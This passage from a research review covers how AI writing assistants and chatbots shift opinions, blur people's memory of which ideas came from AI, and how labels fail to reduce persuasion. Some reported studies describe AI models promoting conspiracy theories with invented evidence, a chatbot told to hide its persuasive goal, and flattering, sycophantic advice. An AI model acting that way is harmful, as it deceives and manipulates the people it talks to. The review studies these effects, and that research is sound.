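Another possibility is self-persuasion, in which people become convinced by arguments they produce themselves. Williams-Ceci described several versions of this to Dolan. People may change their opinion to fit what they have written because the mismatch is uncomfortable (cognitive dissonance), or they may infer their opinion from their text, as an outsider would (self-perception). They may also find one side's points easier to recall after spending several minutes on that side (biased scanning).

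The narrowing that Bhat and colleagues describe could be enough by itself to change what a writer believes. A writer might judge every suggestion fairly and accept only true ones, yet still end up with one-sided considerations because the assistant offered no others.

The fixed list in the first 2026 experiment is the best test of how much exposure to the arguments alone changes beliefs. The list had less effect than the assistant, so reading the arguments beforehand does not explain the whole shift. Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that the influence comes partly from people working the AI's viewpoints into their own writing. That is plausible, but the list group read the arguments all at once before starting, while the assistant group saw them one at a time, as continuations of their own sentences. This difference in timing could account for the assistant's larger effect even if working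 the viewpoints into their writing had no influence.

People who accepted none of the AI's suggestions also shifted their views, so inserting the AI's words probably isn't necessary for the effect. They may still have persuaded themselves by making the same points in their own words.

*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a more open form of co-writing. Participants wrote a story about their own life after a policy failure, while an AI suggested the next few words. Others read an expert-written story on the same issue or used the AI to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. In an experiment on satellite cybersecurity with 894 people, co-writing the policy story raised support for protective policies by 0.54 SD compared with reading and 0.67 SD compared with unrelated writing. In an experiment on science funding with 1,007 people, the corresponding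 differences were 0.16 SD and 0.10 SD, and the 0.10 SD difference could be due to chance.

The amount of AI text that participants accepted was unrelated to their attitudes afterwards. This is evidence against the idea that people are persuaded more when they adopt more of the AI's words. It is consistent with self-persuasion, since people who ignored the suggestions still wrote a story about the harm themselves. But participants wrote about their own lives, while the expert-written stories were about other people, so personal relevance could explain why writing had more effect than reading.

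Existing opinions may explain why the effect differed between the two topics. Among people who said they were more familiar with science funding, co-writing had almost no effect on attitudes. A resident who has complained about Mill Road for years will probably change their opinion less than someone who has never thought about bus lanes.

The comparisons so far suggest that co-writing with an AI affects beliefs more than reading alone, but they don't show whether this is because writers persuade themselves or because they consider a narrower range of ideas. A better experiment would show everyone the same suggestions at the same moments and prevent half the writers from using them. Another group could list their own ideas before the assistant appeared, as Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Science News he does. If the narrower range of ideas causes the shift, listing ideas first should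 reduce it.

### Warnings

In the second 2026 experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and told others afterwards. Both groups' views shifted as much as those of participants who were told nothing.

Warnings have made AI less persuasive in chat experiments. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who held a view that most academic economists reject, for example about the benefits of rent control. ChatGPT then argued for the economists' position over three rounds. Agreement with the original view fell by 1.20 points on a 0–4 scale among people who saw no warning, and by 0.86 points, or 28% less, among people who first read that ChatGPT was biased against their own political party. ChatGPT was instructed to stay truthful and was defending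 expert consensus, so in this case the warning made people harder to correct.

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a more general warning that language models can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning cut persuasion by 48%, an average of percentages calculated separately for each topic and style of argument. When Orchinik and Rand pooled the raw changes instead, the warning reduced persuasion by about 2.1 points, compared with a shift of about 8.4 points among unwarned participants, a reduction closer to a quarter. The two averages weight the experiments differently, so it is clearer that the warning helped than how much it helped. People's overall trust in generative AI did not clearly fall.

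Orchinik and Rand gave some participants an extra warning that named the position the AI would argue for. It worked no better than the general warning, so vague wording is unlikely to explain why the general warning failed with autocomplete.

Sample size might explain part of it. The autocomplete experiment divided 1,097 people into at least four groups. If the groups were equal and the SD of opinion change was 1 point on the five-point scale, the margin of error for comparing two of them would be about 0.17 points. A warning that reduced a half-point shift by 28% would change it by only 0.14 points, which the researchers could easily have missed. They would probably have detected a reduction of half.

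The chat participants also had a clearer reason to resist. DiGiuseppe and Robison's chatbot always argued against something the participant believed, and Orchinik and Rand's did so for everyone except people near the middle of the scale. In the autocomplete experiment, the AI's position depended on the topic, so it agreed with some of the writers. A warning that an assistant is biased may have little effect on people who find its sentences obviously right. The researchers could use the opinions they collected weeks earlier to test whether the warning helped the people whom the assistant contradicted.

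The chat format may also make an AI's arguments easier to resist. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that people who read the study's strongest warning wrote more and argued back more. A chat gives people a visible opponent and a place to reply. With autocomplete, an accepted suggestion becomes part of the writer's own case, and distrusting the assistant may do little to weaken an argument the writer now regards as their own. That would also explain why a warning after writing failed. Still, a few of the autocomplete users Bhat and colleagues interviewed noticed the slant and argued against it in their essays.

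These explanations remain guesses because the studies differed in topic, model, warning and format. Randomly assigning people to chat or autocomplete, with and without the same warning, would test whether the format matters. Williams-Ceci suggested to Dolan that a warning might need to appear beside each biased suggestion as the person writes.

### After the session

None of these co-writing experiments followed writers beyond the session, and a search found no others that did. The second 2026 experiment measured people's initial views weeks before they wrote, so the gap doesn't show how long the change lasted afterward.

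In chat studies, a quarter to two-fifths of the effect persisted after a month, but this may not hold for writing with an AI. An opinion that people have defended in their own words could last longer than one they merely heard, especially if they forget that the idea came from an assistant. It could also fade as soon as they have sent what they wrote. Williams-Ceci and colleagues surveyed their participants twice, weeks apart. A third survey a month after the writing, including the people who wrote alone, would give a first estimate of how much of the change persists.

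## Do people remember which ideas came from an AI?

Suppose a local reporter asks the Mill Road resident, a month after the vote, who first thought of the argument about delivery vans. The resident remembers the argument, but to answer, they also need source memory, which is memory for where an idea came from.

The dominant theory of source memory is the source monitoring framework, which Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993) set out in *Source Monitoring*. On this theory, a memory rarely includes a tag that identifies its source, so people infer the source from whatever else they remember, such as what they saw, where they were and what they were thinking. Johnson and Mitchell, in an encyclopedia entry also called *Source Monitoring*, explain that memories of real events usually contain more sights, times and places, while memories of imagined events contain more traces of the person's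 own mental effort. The resident might picture the point about the vans on a screen and correctly credit the chatbot, or remember struggling to phrase it and conclude that it was their own.

People usually judge quickly where an idea came from. If they remember few useful details, they may go by how familiar the idea feels or how easily it comes to mind, and a chatbot's idea can feel as familiar as one of their own. They can also check more slowly against other facts. A resident who has never been near the school might realise that they probably didn't think of the side street on their own. People tend to check more carefully when a mistake would have serious consequences.

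People are more likely to misremember where an idea came from when two sources resemble each other, or when they were distracted at the time. Experiments in *Contexts of Cryptomnesia* support both predictions. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) argue that AI-assisted writing makes the sources similar, because a model's suggestions fit the text a person is working on and are easy to edit. Little then distinguishes the suggestions in memory from the person's own words.

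### Unconscious plagiarism

Source amnesia can lead people to present somebody else's idea as their own without realising it, which psychologists call unconscious plagiarism, or cryptomnesia. Alan Brown and Dana Murphy began the experimental research on it in 1989. *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall* (Perfect and Stark, 2012) describes their procedure. People in a group take turns suggesting answers to a problem. Each person then tries to list only their own answers, and afterwards to come up with new ones. According to Plagiarism Today's *Is Cryptomnesia Real?* (2018), Brown and Murphy's participants claimed other people's ideas as their own in 3% to 9% of cases.

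People can also mistake a machine's contributions for their own. In *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993), participants took turns with a "computer partner" to find words in puzzles, then tried to recall the words they had found themselves. They plagiarised substantially more than Brown and Murphy's participants, but the tasks also differed, so the computer may not have been the reason.

People mistake someone else's idea for their own much more often when they work on it after hearing it. Perfect and Stark had groups of four students think of unusual uses for objects such as a brick. Right afterwards, the students wrote down three improvements to some of the ideas, imagined others, and did not see the rest again. A week later, they tried to list the ideas they had come up with themselves. Each student wrongly claimed an average of 0.26 ideas from those they had not seen again and about 1.36 from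 those they had improved.

The students also recalled more of their own ideas if they had improved them, but not enough to make up for the extra errors. Of the unimproved ideas they listed, about 16% belonged to someone else, compared with 36% of the improved ones. In a second experiment, about university life, the figures were 27% and 41%. Each experiment had fewer than 30 participants, but Perfect and Stark had found the same effect in several earlier studies.

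Those studies suggest that improving an idea causes the confusion. Plagiarism did not increase when people imagined an idea that somebody else had improved, or when they heard that judges had rated an idea as excellent. Offering people money to avoid the error did not eliminate it. Perfect and Stark think that improving an idea takes much the same mental effort as inventing one, so people later remember improving an idea as having invented it. *Claiming hidden memories as one's own ideas* (2013), a review of two decades of research, also favours source monitoring as the explanation for unconscious plagiarism.

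The writers Bhat and colleagues studied did similar work when they edited an AI's text, as did the Mill Road resident, who added a line about their own shop.

### A week after using a chatbot

Zindulka and colleagues directly tested whether people remember what came from an AI. They asked 184 adults in the US and UK to suggest solutions to eight problems, such as plastic waste in the oceans. Participants gave five ideas per problem, each a few keywords long, then wrote a sentence about each of their 40 ideas. They alternated between working alone and working with a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. When they used the chatbot, they had to paste in its text and could only delete words from it, so the sentences they made with AI were in the AI's wording.

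About a week later, participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 new ones. For each sentence they recognised, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI, and whether they had written the sentence alone or with AI. The table shows the estimated share of correct answers.

| Idea from | Sentence from | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 91.5% |
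| AI | Participant | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Participant | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

Zindulka and colleagues report these differences as changes in odds, the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. When people did everything themselves, they were right about where an idea came from 92.4% of the time, which is odds of about 12 to 1. When they put an AI's idea into their own words, they were right only 37.7% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin, and they usually said the idea was theirs. The odds in that case were about 0.6 to 1, or 95% lower. When the idea was theirs and the AI wrote the sentence, the odds were 86% lower than when they did everything themselves. These percentages make the drops in accuracy sound bigger than they were.

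The test probably contributed to this result. Participants saw the sentence but not the original keywords, and 58% said they had sometimes used the writing style as a clue. Someone who recognises their own prose may assume the idea was theirs too, which would explain why people did better when the idea and the sentence had the same source. It can't be the whole explanation, because people who always gave the same answer for the idea as for the sentence would have been right about the idea only about 20% of the time in each mixed condition. Still, a council officer asking a resident about an old letter would probably show it to them, which would give the same misleading clue.

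These results suggest that the resident would probably remember getting the point about the vans from the chatbot if they had pasted in most of its text, but would probably claim the point as their own if they had rewritten it in their own words.

People would also sound sure of their answers. Participants rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. For AI ideas they had put into their own words, their confidence averaged 80, only 5 points lower than for work that was entirely theirs, though they were right less than half as often. For these ideas, they were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. At the end of the test, participants overestimated their overall accuracy by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences.

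### Memory and guessing

A person who correctly names the source may have remembered it or guessed. Zindulka and colleagues separated the two with a multinomial processing tree, a model that breaks each answer into steps and estimates the probability of each one. The person first either recognises the item or doesn't. If they recognise it, they remember its source with probability $s$. If they don't remember the source, they guess "AI" with probability $\beta$.

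For ideas, the estimates were $s = 0.39$ and $\beta = 0.43$. To claim an AI's idea, a person who recognises it has to forget the source and then guess "mine":

$$(1-s)(1-\beta) = 0.61 \times 0.57 \approx 0.35$$

People would therefore claim as their own about 35% of the AI ideas they recognised, and would credit the AI with about 26% (0.61 × 0.43) of their own ideas.

For sentences, the estimates were $s = 0.62$ and $\beta = 0.60$. At these values, people would claim 0.38 × 0.40, or about 15%, of the AI's sentences as their own, and credit the AI with about 23% of the sentences they wrote. When unsure of the source, people tended to claim ideas but credit the AI with sentences. Zindulka and colleagues suggest that an idea feels like one's own thought because it has little visible detail, while people associate fluent sentences with a chatbot.

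The model uses a single value of $s$ for both sources, so these calculations assume that people remember the source of an AI's ideas as well as the source of their own. The first table suggests that this may be wrong. People claimed 62% of the AI's ideas when they had written the sentence and 21% when the AI had, an average of roughly 42%. They credited the AI with about 22% of their own ideas. An $s$ of 0.27 for AI ideas and 0.49 for people's own would produce those averages without any change in guessing, but so would a stronger tendency to guess "mine". The 35% is best treated as a rough average, and the gap between 62% and 21% matters more to an investigator with one particular letter.

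The experiment also differed from ordinary writing in ways that could make memory better or worse. Participants did all the work in one session, on problems chosen to be uncontroversial, and could not look back at their chats. Somebody who writes with a chatbot every day might remember sources less well than they did. But six participants said sources were easier to remember for topics they already knew, so a resident with strong views on Mill Road might remember them better.

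### Readers' memory for AI sources

The neighbour and the councillor did not write the letter, so they have no memory of producing it. They would know that a chatbot was involved only if somebody told them and they remembered it.

In *Who—or What—Told You?*, Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026) tested whether readers remember the source of a statement without being prompted to. They asked 101 German speakers to imagine preparing for a pub quiz and showed them 84 trivia statements, each in a simplified screenshot of one of six websites. Three of the sites, such as ChatGPT, had AI-written content, and three, such as Wikipedia, had human-written content. After a short unrelated task, participants took an unannounced test on the same 84 statements and 42 new ones. For each statement, they said which website it had appeared on or that it was new.

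The method, which psychologists call "Who Said What?", uses people's mistakes to find out what they remember. Suppose someone read a statement on ChatGPT's page but has forgotten which site it was. If they remember that it was an AI site, any wrong answer will be one of the other two AI sites. If they have forgotten that too and guess among all six sites, about 40% of their wrong answers will be AI sites, because two of the five possible wrong answers are. The further the share rises above 40%, the more people must have remembered about the type of source.

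Metzger and colleagues estimated how likely people were to remember, rather than guess, which kind of site a statement came from. The probability was 0.00 for AI sites (margin of error about 0.12) and 0.12 for human-written sites (margin of error about 0.10). These ranges overlap, so people may not have remembered human sources any better than AI ones.

The main limitation is that participants remembered hardly any sources. They were good at telling old statements from new, but their estimated chance of remembering the specific website was 0.01 for AI sites and 0.05 for human-written ones. They may have ignored the websites, which don't matter much in a pub quiz. The experiment therefore can't show that AI sources are especially easy to forget. It does suggest that people can read and remember a claim without taking in its source, because the test came in the same session, leaving little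 time for memories to fade. Metzger and colleagues plan to repeat the experiment with more noticeable sources.

### The sleeper effect

Readers who dismiss an argument because they distrust its source may become more persuaded by it if they later remember the argument but forget the source. Psychologists call this the sleeper effect. Researchers first reported it in 1949, after finding that a US Army film shown to soldiers during the Second World War seemed to have changed their opinions more after nine weeks than after five days.

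Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale students articles on four topics and varied the source named at the end of each. For example, some students read an article about atomic submarines attributed to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and others read the same text attributed to the Soviet newspaper Pravda. The main analysis covers the 61 students who attended all three sessions.

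Hovland and Weiss counted the cases in which a student moved towards an article's position and subtracted those in which a student moved away. Straight after reading, the net shift was 23.0% of cases for trusted sources and 6.6% for distrusted ones. Four weeks later, it had fallen to 12.3% for trusted sources and risen to 14.0% for distrusted ones, so trusted sources no longer had an advantage.

Yet more than half of the students could still name the sources after four weeks. Hovland and Weiss concluded that the effect only requires people to stop thinking of the source when they think about the topic. A person could therefore name the source if asked and still hold an opinion that no longer takes it into account.

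Later researchers often failed to reproduce the rise. *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) combined 72 data sets. Among people who had a reason to discount the message, agreement rose by 0.08 SD over time, but it rose by the same amount among people who had seen no message. On average, then, distrusted messages did not become more persuasive. Among people who had a reason to trust the message, agreement fell by about 0.2 SD.

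A true rise requires particular conditions. *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects* (Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues, 1988) starts from four conditions that earlier researchers had identified. The message has to be persuasive on its own, and the reason for distrust has to cancel the message's initial effect completely. People then have to separate the message from that reason in memory, and do so while the message still has some influence.

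Across 17 experiments, Pratkanis and colleagues found the effect mostly when people learned the reason for distrust after reading the message. In the last experiment, agreement rose by 0.30 SD over six weeks when the reason came after a 1,000-word message, but did not rise when it came before. They propose that the message and the reason both fade, but the reason fades faster. Kumkale and Albarracín also found stronger effects among people who were better able or more motivated to think about the message. When readers were persuaded at first despite the reason for distrust, their agreement tended to fade as usual.

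A label that says "AI helped to write this" might produce a sleeper effect. In the invented figures for Mill Road, the letter lowered readers' support for the bus lane by 5 points at first, and a month later the effect had shrunk to 2 points. If the letter had carried the footer that PAS recommends, and readers had dismissed the argument because of it, the initial effect would have been zero. If they later remembered the vans but no longer thought about the footer, the effect might grow to 2 points. The footer's position after the message makes a sleeper effect more likely.

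But if readers see the footer and are just as persuaded, the letter's effect would start at 5 points and fade to 2, as it would without the footer. In an experiment described in the next section, AI labels did not make messages less persuasive. If that is typical, readers may well forget that an argument came from an AI, but forgetting won't make them believe it more.

Warnings did weaken persuasion in the chat experiments by DiGiuseppe and Robison and by Orchinik and Rand. Even there, a sleeper effect seems unlikely, because the warnings came before the conversation and removed only part of the conversation's effect. A warning's benefit could still wear off, leaving warned and unwarned people with similar opinions. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* argues that warnings on fake news help only briefly. A friend may also pass on a fake story without its warning, just as the neighbour passed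 on the point about the vans without mentioning a chatbot.

### Surveys and disclosure rules

Asking people which of their arguments came from a chatbot could give a wrong measure of AI's role. For example, if 30 of 100 arguments came from a chatbot and people made mistakes at the rates estimated for ideas, they would claim 35% of the chatbot's arguments as their own and credit it with 26% of theirs. They would correctly attribute about 20 of the 30 arguments to the chatbot and wrongly attribute about 18 of the other 70 to it. The survey would put the chatbot's share at 38%, and nearly half of the arguments in that group would be the writers' own.

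If 80 of the 100 arguments had come from the chatbot, a survey with the same error rates would estimate its share at about 57%. Such surveys would therefore overestimate AI's role where it is small and underestimate it where it is large, and a larger sample would not remove this bias. The error rates would differ outside the experiment, though, and people who have never used a chatbot won't credit one with a quarter of their ideas.

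Zindulka and colleagues asked about individual ideas and sentences, not whether a person had used AI at all. The Mill Road resident will probably remember opening a chatbot to write to the council, even if they can't say which points came from it. A survey may therefore get more accurate answers by asking "Did you use AI for this letter?" than by asking "Which arguments came from AI?", although the answers will show less about where the arguments came from.

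Disclosure rules have the same weakness when they ask for details long after the writing was done. Zindulka and colleagues cite academic journals that ask about AI use in manuscripts drafted before the rule existed, and courts that may ask lawyers, months after filing, which parts of a document an AI generated. In the University of Bayreuth's *Bayreuth Study Reveals Memory Gaps Regarding AI-Generated Content* (2026), Zindulka says it is unrealistic to expect students to disclose the details of their AI use from memory, and recommends documenting the process from the start. A council could at least ask people about AI when they submit a letter, rather than after a controversial vote. A saved writing history, which a later section examines, would not depend on memory.

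An incorrect disclosure is also poor evidence of dishonesty. Some people do conceal their use of AI. Zindulka and colleagues cite earlier work in which people felt little ownership of AI-generated text but still did not publicly name the AI as its author. Others misremember, and an investigator who has only their answers can't tell the two groups apart. Asking how confident they are doesn't help, since participants who had reworded an AI's idea were equally confident whether they were right or wrong.

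Recall is even less reliable for judging influence. To say whether an AI-generated argument changed their mind, a person would have to remember its source and know what they would have believed without it. Randomised experiments avoid both problems by comparing people who were shown the argument with people who weren't, so participants don't need to remember the source.

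## What happens when AI-assisted opinions reach readers under a human name?

The officer who opens the Mill Road letter sees a resident's name at the bottom and no sign of a chatbot. The officer will probably assume the tone, confidence and reasons are the resident's own, and may form an opinion of the resident as well as of the bus lane.

Röttger and colleagues compared each writer's own paragraph with an AI draft that the same writer had edited. Because the writer is the same in both cases, any consistent difference in how readers see the writer comes from the text. Comparing letters by AI users with letters by other people would not isolate the AI's effect, because the two groups may differ in education or politics.

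In the main study, 10,017 UK adults each rated ten paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved. They gave each paragraph 29 ratings, on the writer's political opinion, personality, emotions and background and on the quality of the writing. Follow-up studies brought the totals to 2,939 writers and 11,091 raters. The main analysis excludes the 16% of cases in which writers preferred their own paragraph, since people would rarely send a draft they liked less. Including those cases did not change the findings.

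All 29 ratings shifted when AI had helped. The table shows four of these shifts and how acceptable writers said they would find each one, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| How the writing or writer seemed | Change with AI (points) | Acceptability to writers |
|---|---|---|
| More informative | +23.4 | 72.5 |
| Clearer | +9.5 | 80.8 |
| More relevant | +8.7 | 71.7 |
| More extreme | +4.5 | 35.0 |

Readers saw AI-assisted writers as more confident, more hopeful and less angry. The odds that a reader placed the writer in a higher education bracket were 5.3 times as high when the writer had used AI.

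The writers also became harder to tell apart. Those who seemed unsure in their own words gained about 18 points of apparent confidence, while those who already seemed sure gained fewer than 3. A councillor reading AI-assisted letters would therefore struggle to tell residents who feel strongly about the bus lane from those who mildly dislike it.

Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions of the writers with what the writers reported about themselves, and found that the impressions were less accurate when the text was AI-assisted. This suggests that the AI was not simply revealing convictions that clumsy prose had hidden.

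These shifts were smaller, but did not disappear, when writers supplied more of the content. Across the 20 ratings on a 0–100 scale, the average shift was 10.5 points when the AI received only a number for the writer's level of agreement, and 6.0 when it received a finished paragraph to improve. A resident whose argument is entirely their own can still come across as more confident and better educated after the AI edits it.

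### Disclaimers, instructions and reranking

Writers disliked the idea of seeming more extreme, yet they accepted paragraphs that had this effect. To test whether they were unaware of it, Röttger and colleagues showed some of 669 new writers a disclaimer, such as a warning that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. These writers had to acknowledge the disclaimer before editing and again before choosing a paragraph. The disclaimers made no reliable difference to how often writers edited the AI's text or preferred it.

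Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance is an unlikely explanation. But a writer can know that AI tends to exaggerate and still miss the exaggeration in the paragraph they are reading. Each version of the disclaimer also went to fewer than 200 writers, too few to detect a small change.

Instructing the AI to preserve the writer's position made little difference. The average exaggeration fell from 7.4 points to 6.2, a drop that could be due to chance.

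Reranking the AI's drafts cut the exaggeration to 3.4 points, but the share of cases in which writers preferred the AI's paragraph fell from 58.9% to 48.8%. The AI wrote several drafts, and a model trained on the earlier ratings predicted how extreme readers would find each one. Another model used the writer's bullet points to predict how extreme readers would find the writer's own paragraph. The system then picked the draft whose predicted rating was closest to that of the writer's paragraph, penalizing exaggeration more heavily than moderation.

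The chosen drafts had also lost some of the confidence and clarity that writers liked. Readers who find a writer extreme also tend to find that writer confident and clear, so it is hard to make a writer seem less extreme without also making them seem less confident and clear. Röttger and colleagues point out that AI companies have little incentive to offer a more faithful assistant if their users like it less.

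### Trust and persuasion

Two experiments with another 8,798 readers tested whether these impressions have consequences. In the first, 802 readers received 20p per paragraph and could send any amount of it to the author. They believed that the researchers would triple the money and that the author would decide how much to return, so sending more indicated trust. Readers sent AI-assisted writers 1.56p more on average.

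The other 7,996 readers rated their agreement with a proposal before and after reading a paragraph about it. The AI-assisted paragraphs moved them 1.41 points further than paragraphs the same writers had composed alone. This difference is only the AI's contribution to the paragraphs' effect. If the AI contributed 1.4 of the 5 points by which the invented Mill Road letter lowered support, the resident's unaided letter would still have lowered it by 3.6 points.

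For both experiments, Röttger and colleagues picked the 200 pairs of paragraphs in which the AI had changed readers' impressions most and the 200 in which it had changed them least, so 1.41 points may not be the effect of a typical AI-assisted paragraph. Where the AI had changed impressions a lot, its paragraphs were 2.87 points more persuasive and earned 2.49p more trust. Where it had changed them little, its paragraphs earned 0.58p more trust and were not detectably more persuasive.

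Röttger and colleagues infer that distortion makes AI-assisted writing more persuasive. It would be odd if this were the only cause, because their measure of distortion includes gains in clarity and informativeness, and the AI changed impressions most when the writer's own paragraph was weak.

A pair with high distortion therefore often consists of a poor paragraph and a competent one, and the competent one would probably persuade more people even if it portrayed its writer accurately. Informativeness also rose more than any other rating in the table, and the chat experiments linked persuasion to the amount of information. To separate these causes, researchers would need to compare paragraphs that give the same reasons in more and less confident tones.

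### Telling readers about the AI

None of these readers knew that AI had helped. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether knowing would matter. The researchers showed 1,601 Americans an AI-generated message on one of four little-discussed policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had generated it, told others that a human policy expert had written it, and gave the rest no label.

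About 92% of the people who saw a label believed it. The messages moved opinion by 9.74 points on average, and the labels made no detectable difference to persuasion, judgements of accuracy or willingness to share. Readers who saw the AI label moved 0.11 points further than readers who saw no label, with a margin of error of about 1.8 points, so the AI label could still reduce the effect by up to about a sixth, but probably not by more. Older people, however, were persuaded less by messages labelled as AI-written than by messages labelled as human-written.

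Other experiments have found that labels do matter. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes one in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labelled as AI-generated. But people can rate an argument poorly and still move towards its conclusion, which is why Gallegos and colleagues measured opinions directly. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* reports that an "AI-written" label weakened corrections of health misinformation, and that strong arguments partly offset this effect. Gallegos and colleagues used evidence-based messages with the factual errors removed, which may have been strong enough that the source didn't matter.

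Labels also work better on images than on written arguments. In two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels reduced belief in a post's central claim by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. A photograph is evidence that something happened, and it loses that value if an AI made it, but the point about delivery vans can be true whoever wrote it.

In chat, an AI's persuasiveness seems to depend on whether people learn its purpose. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. It moved people 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 points with a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated, a disclosure European law now requires of chatbots. When the label also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including one to hide its persuasive goal, the shift fell to 6.3 points.

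Nearly everyone in that experiment recognised the chatbot as AI even without a label, so the label added little information. That can't explain the result for written messages, because only 31% of the readers who saw no label in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues thought an AI had written the text. A better explanation for both results may be that the labels didn't change what people knew about the message's purpose. If so, a footer on the Mill Road letter would probably change few minds about the bus lane, since anyone reading an objection already knows its writer wants to persuade them.

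### Disapproval without resistance

Labeling a text as AI-assisted can still damage the writer's reputation. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), one reader who learned that AI had written 30% of a text felt that the author's intention came through less. Complaints about relying too heavily on AI came mostly from readers of texts that were at least 50% AI-written. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 experiments, totaling more than 3,000 participants, in which disclosing AI use reduced trust because the work seemed less legitimate.

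People also object to political campaigns that use AI. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom to imagine a campaign contacting them about an issue they cared about. People rated contact by an AI chatbot more than half a point less acceptable on a seven-point scale than contact by a human campaigner. They also thought worse of the organisation behind it, but were no less willing to take part. Because people only imagined the contact, the study can't show whether the chatbot would have persuaded anyone.

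*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes a similar split for advice from an AI that flatters its users. Explicit warnings slightly lowered people's trust in the AI and how objective they thought it was, but had limited effect on how much its advice influenced them.

*AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* (Walsh, 2025) describes experiments by Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek in which people read arguments against their own position. They were more open to the arguments, and more willing to share them, when they believed an AI had written them, partly because they saw AI as less biased than a person. An average effect near zero could therefore result from some readers distrusting AI while others find it impartial.

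The messages that Gallegos and colleagues tested had no named author, but the Mill Road letter comes from a neighbour. A council officer who sees the footer might accept the point about the vans but doubt that the resident cares much about it, and so give the objection less weight in a summary for councillors. An experiment on labels that measured only the officer's view of the bus lane would not detect this effect.

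### Petitions written with AI

More persuasive writing does not necessarily win more support outside an experiment. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) examines Change.org, where people publish petitions under their own names. In 2023, the site gave users in the United States, Great Britain and Canada an AI writing tool eleven weeks before users in Australia got it. The paper compares changes in petitions from those three countries with changes in Australian petitions over the same period.

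Access to the tool made the typical petition about 54 words longer, an increase of almost half, and made petitions more alike. Independent raters found petitions from people with access better written and more persuasive. But the share that received a comment within 30 days fell by an estimated 2.5 percentage points, which could be chance, and the share reaching ten signatures did not improve.

Corpus and colleagues suggest that the AI may have polished the prose without adding the local knowledge that wins support, that readers may have suspected AI, or that writers may have felt less attached to their petitions and promoted them less. The last possibility matters for tracing, because a more persuasive text has less influence if its author shows it to fewer people. Signatures don't measure changes in belief, though, since many signers already agree with the petition and someone it persuades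 may never sign.

### Passing the argument on

The Mill Road neighbour repeated the point about the vans to other parents. Researchers can measure whether people are persuaded more easily than whether persuaded people generally pass the argument on. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, approached the question by asking people to write mock social media posts.

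Each of 1,272 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, wrote a post about it, and rated how likely they would be to share the post publicly. They then talked to one of four AI models, which was instructed to argue for or against the theory and allowed to invent evidence. Afterwards they wrote and rated a second post. Five language models scored each post's position without being shown which conversation the writer had had. Costello and colleagues counted a person as willing to post in favour of the theory if the post supported it and the person put the chance of sharing it above 50%.

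The table shows what happened when the researchers told the AI to promote the theory.

| Model | Change in belief (points) | Change in share willing to post in favour (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | +8.8 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | +8.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | +4.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | −20.8 |

GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory even when instructed to argue for it. The other three models changed beliefs substantially, but the increases in posting were small enough to be due to chance. When the AI argued against the theory, the share of people willing to post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points and the share willing to post against it rose by 22.2. In conversations where the AI followed its instructions, arguing against a theory shifted posts about three times as much as arguing for it.

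Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they share than about what they privately believe, because spreading a falsehood can damage their reputation. That is plausible, but the experiment had no control group that wrote two posts with an unrelated conversation in between. People might become warier of sharing a conspiracy theory on the second attempt, whatever the AI argues. If that alone lowered the share willing to post in favour by 7.5 percentage points, the true effects would be about 16 points in each direction for a model like Claude, and the asymmetry would disappear. Among people whose beliefs had not moved towards the AI's side, posts also shifted more after debunking, which fits either explanation.

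A mock post shows whether someone will state a position in their own words, and how willing they say they are to publish it. Costello and colleagues cite research in which such intentions were informative about real sharing. But a mock post has no readers, so it cannot show whether the post would persuade anyone else. The scores also measure which side a post takes, not which reasons it gives. Researchers would have to compare each post with the conversation before it to find out whether the writer had repeated an argument from it.

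Conspiracy theories are also unusually embarrassing to share. A parent who mentions delivery vans near a school risks little embarrassment, so the gap between believing a claim and repeating it may be smaller on Mill Road.

### From one person's chatbot to another person's belief

Few studies follow an argument from a model to a writer, then to a reader and the reader's later beliefs. Röttger and colleagues covered most of this path, but they measured readers' opinions immediately and did not ask whether readers repeated anything.

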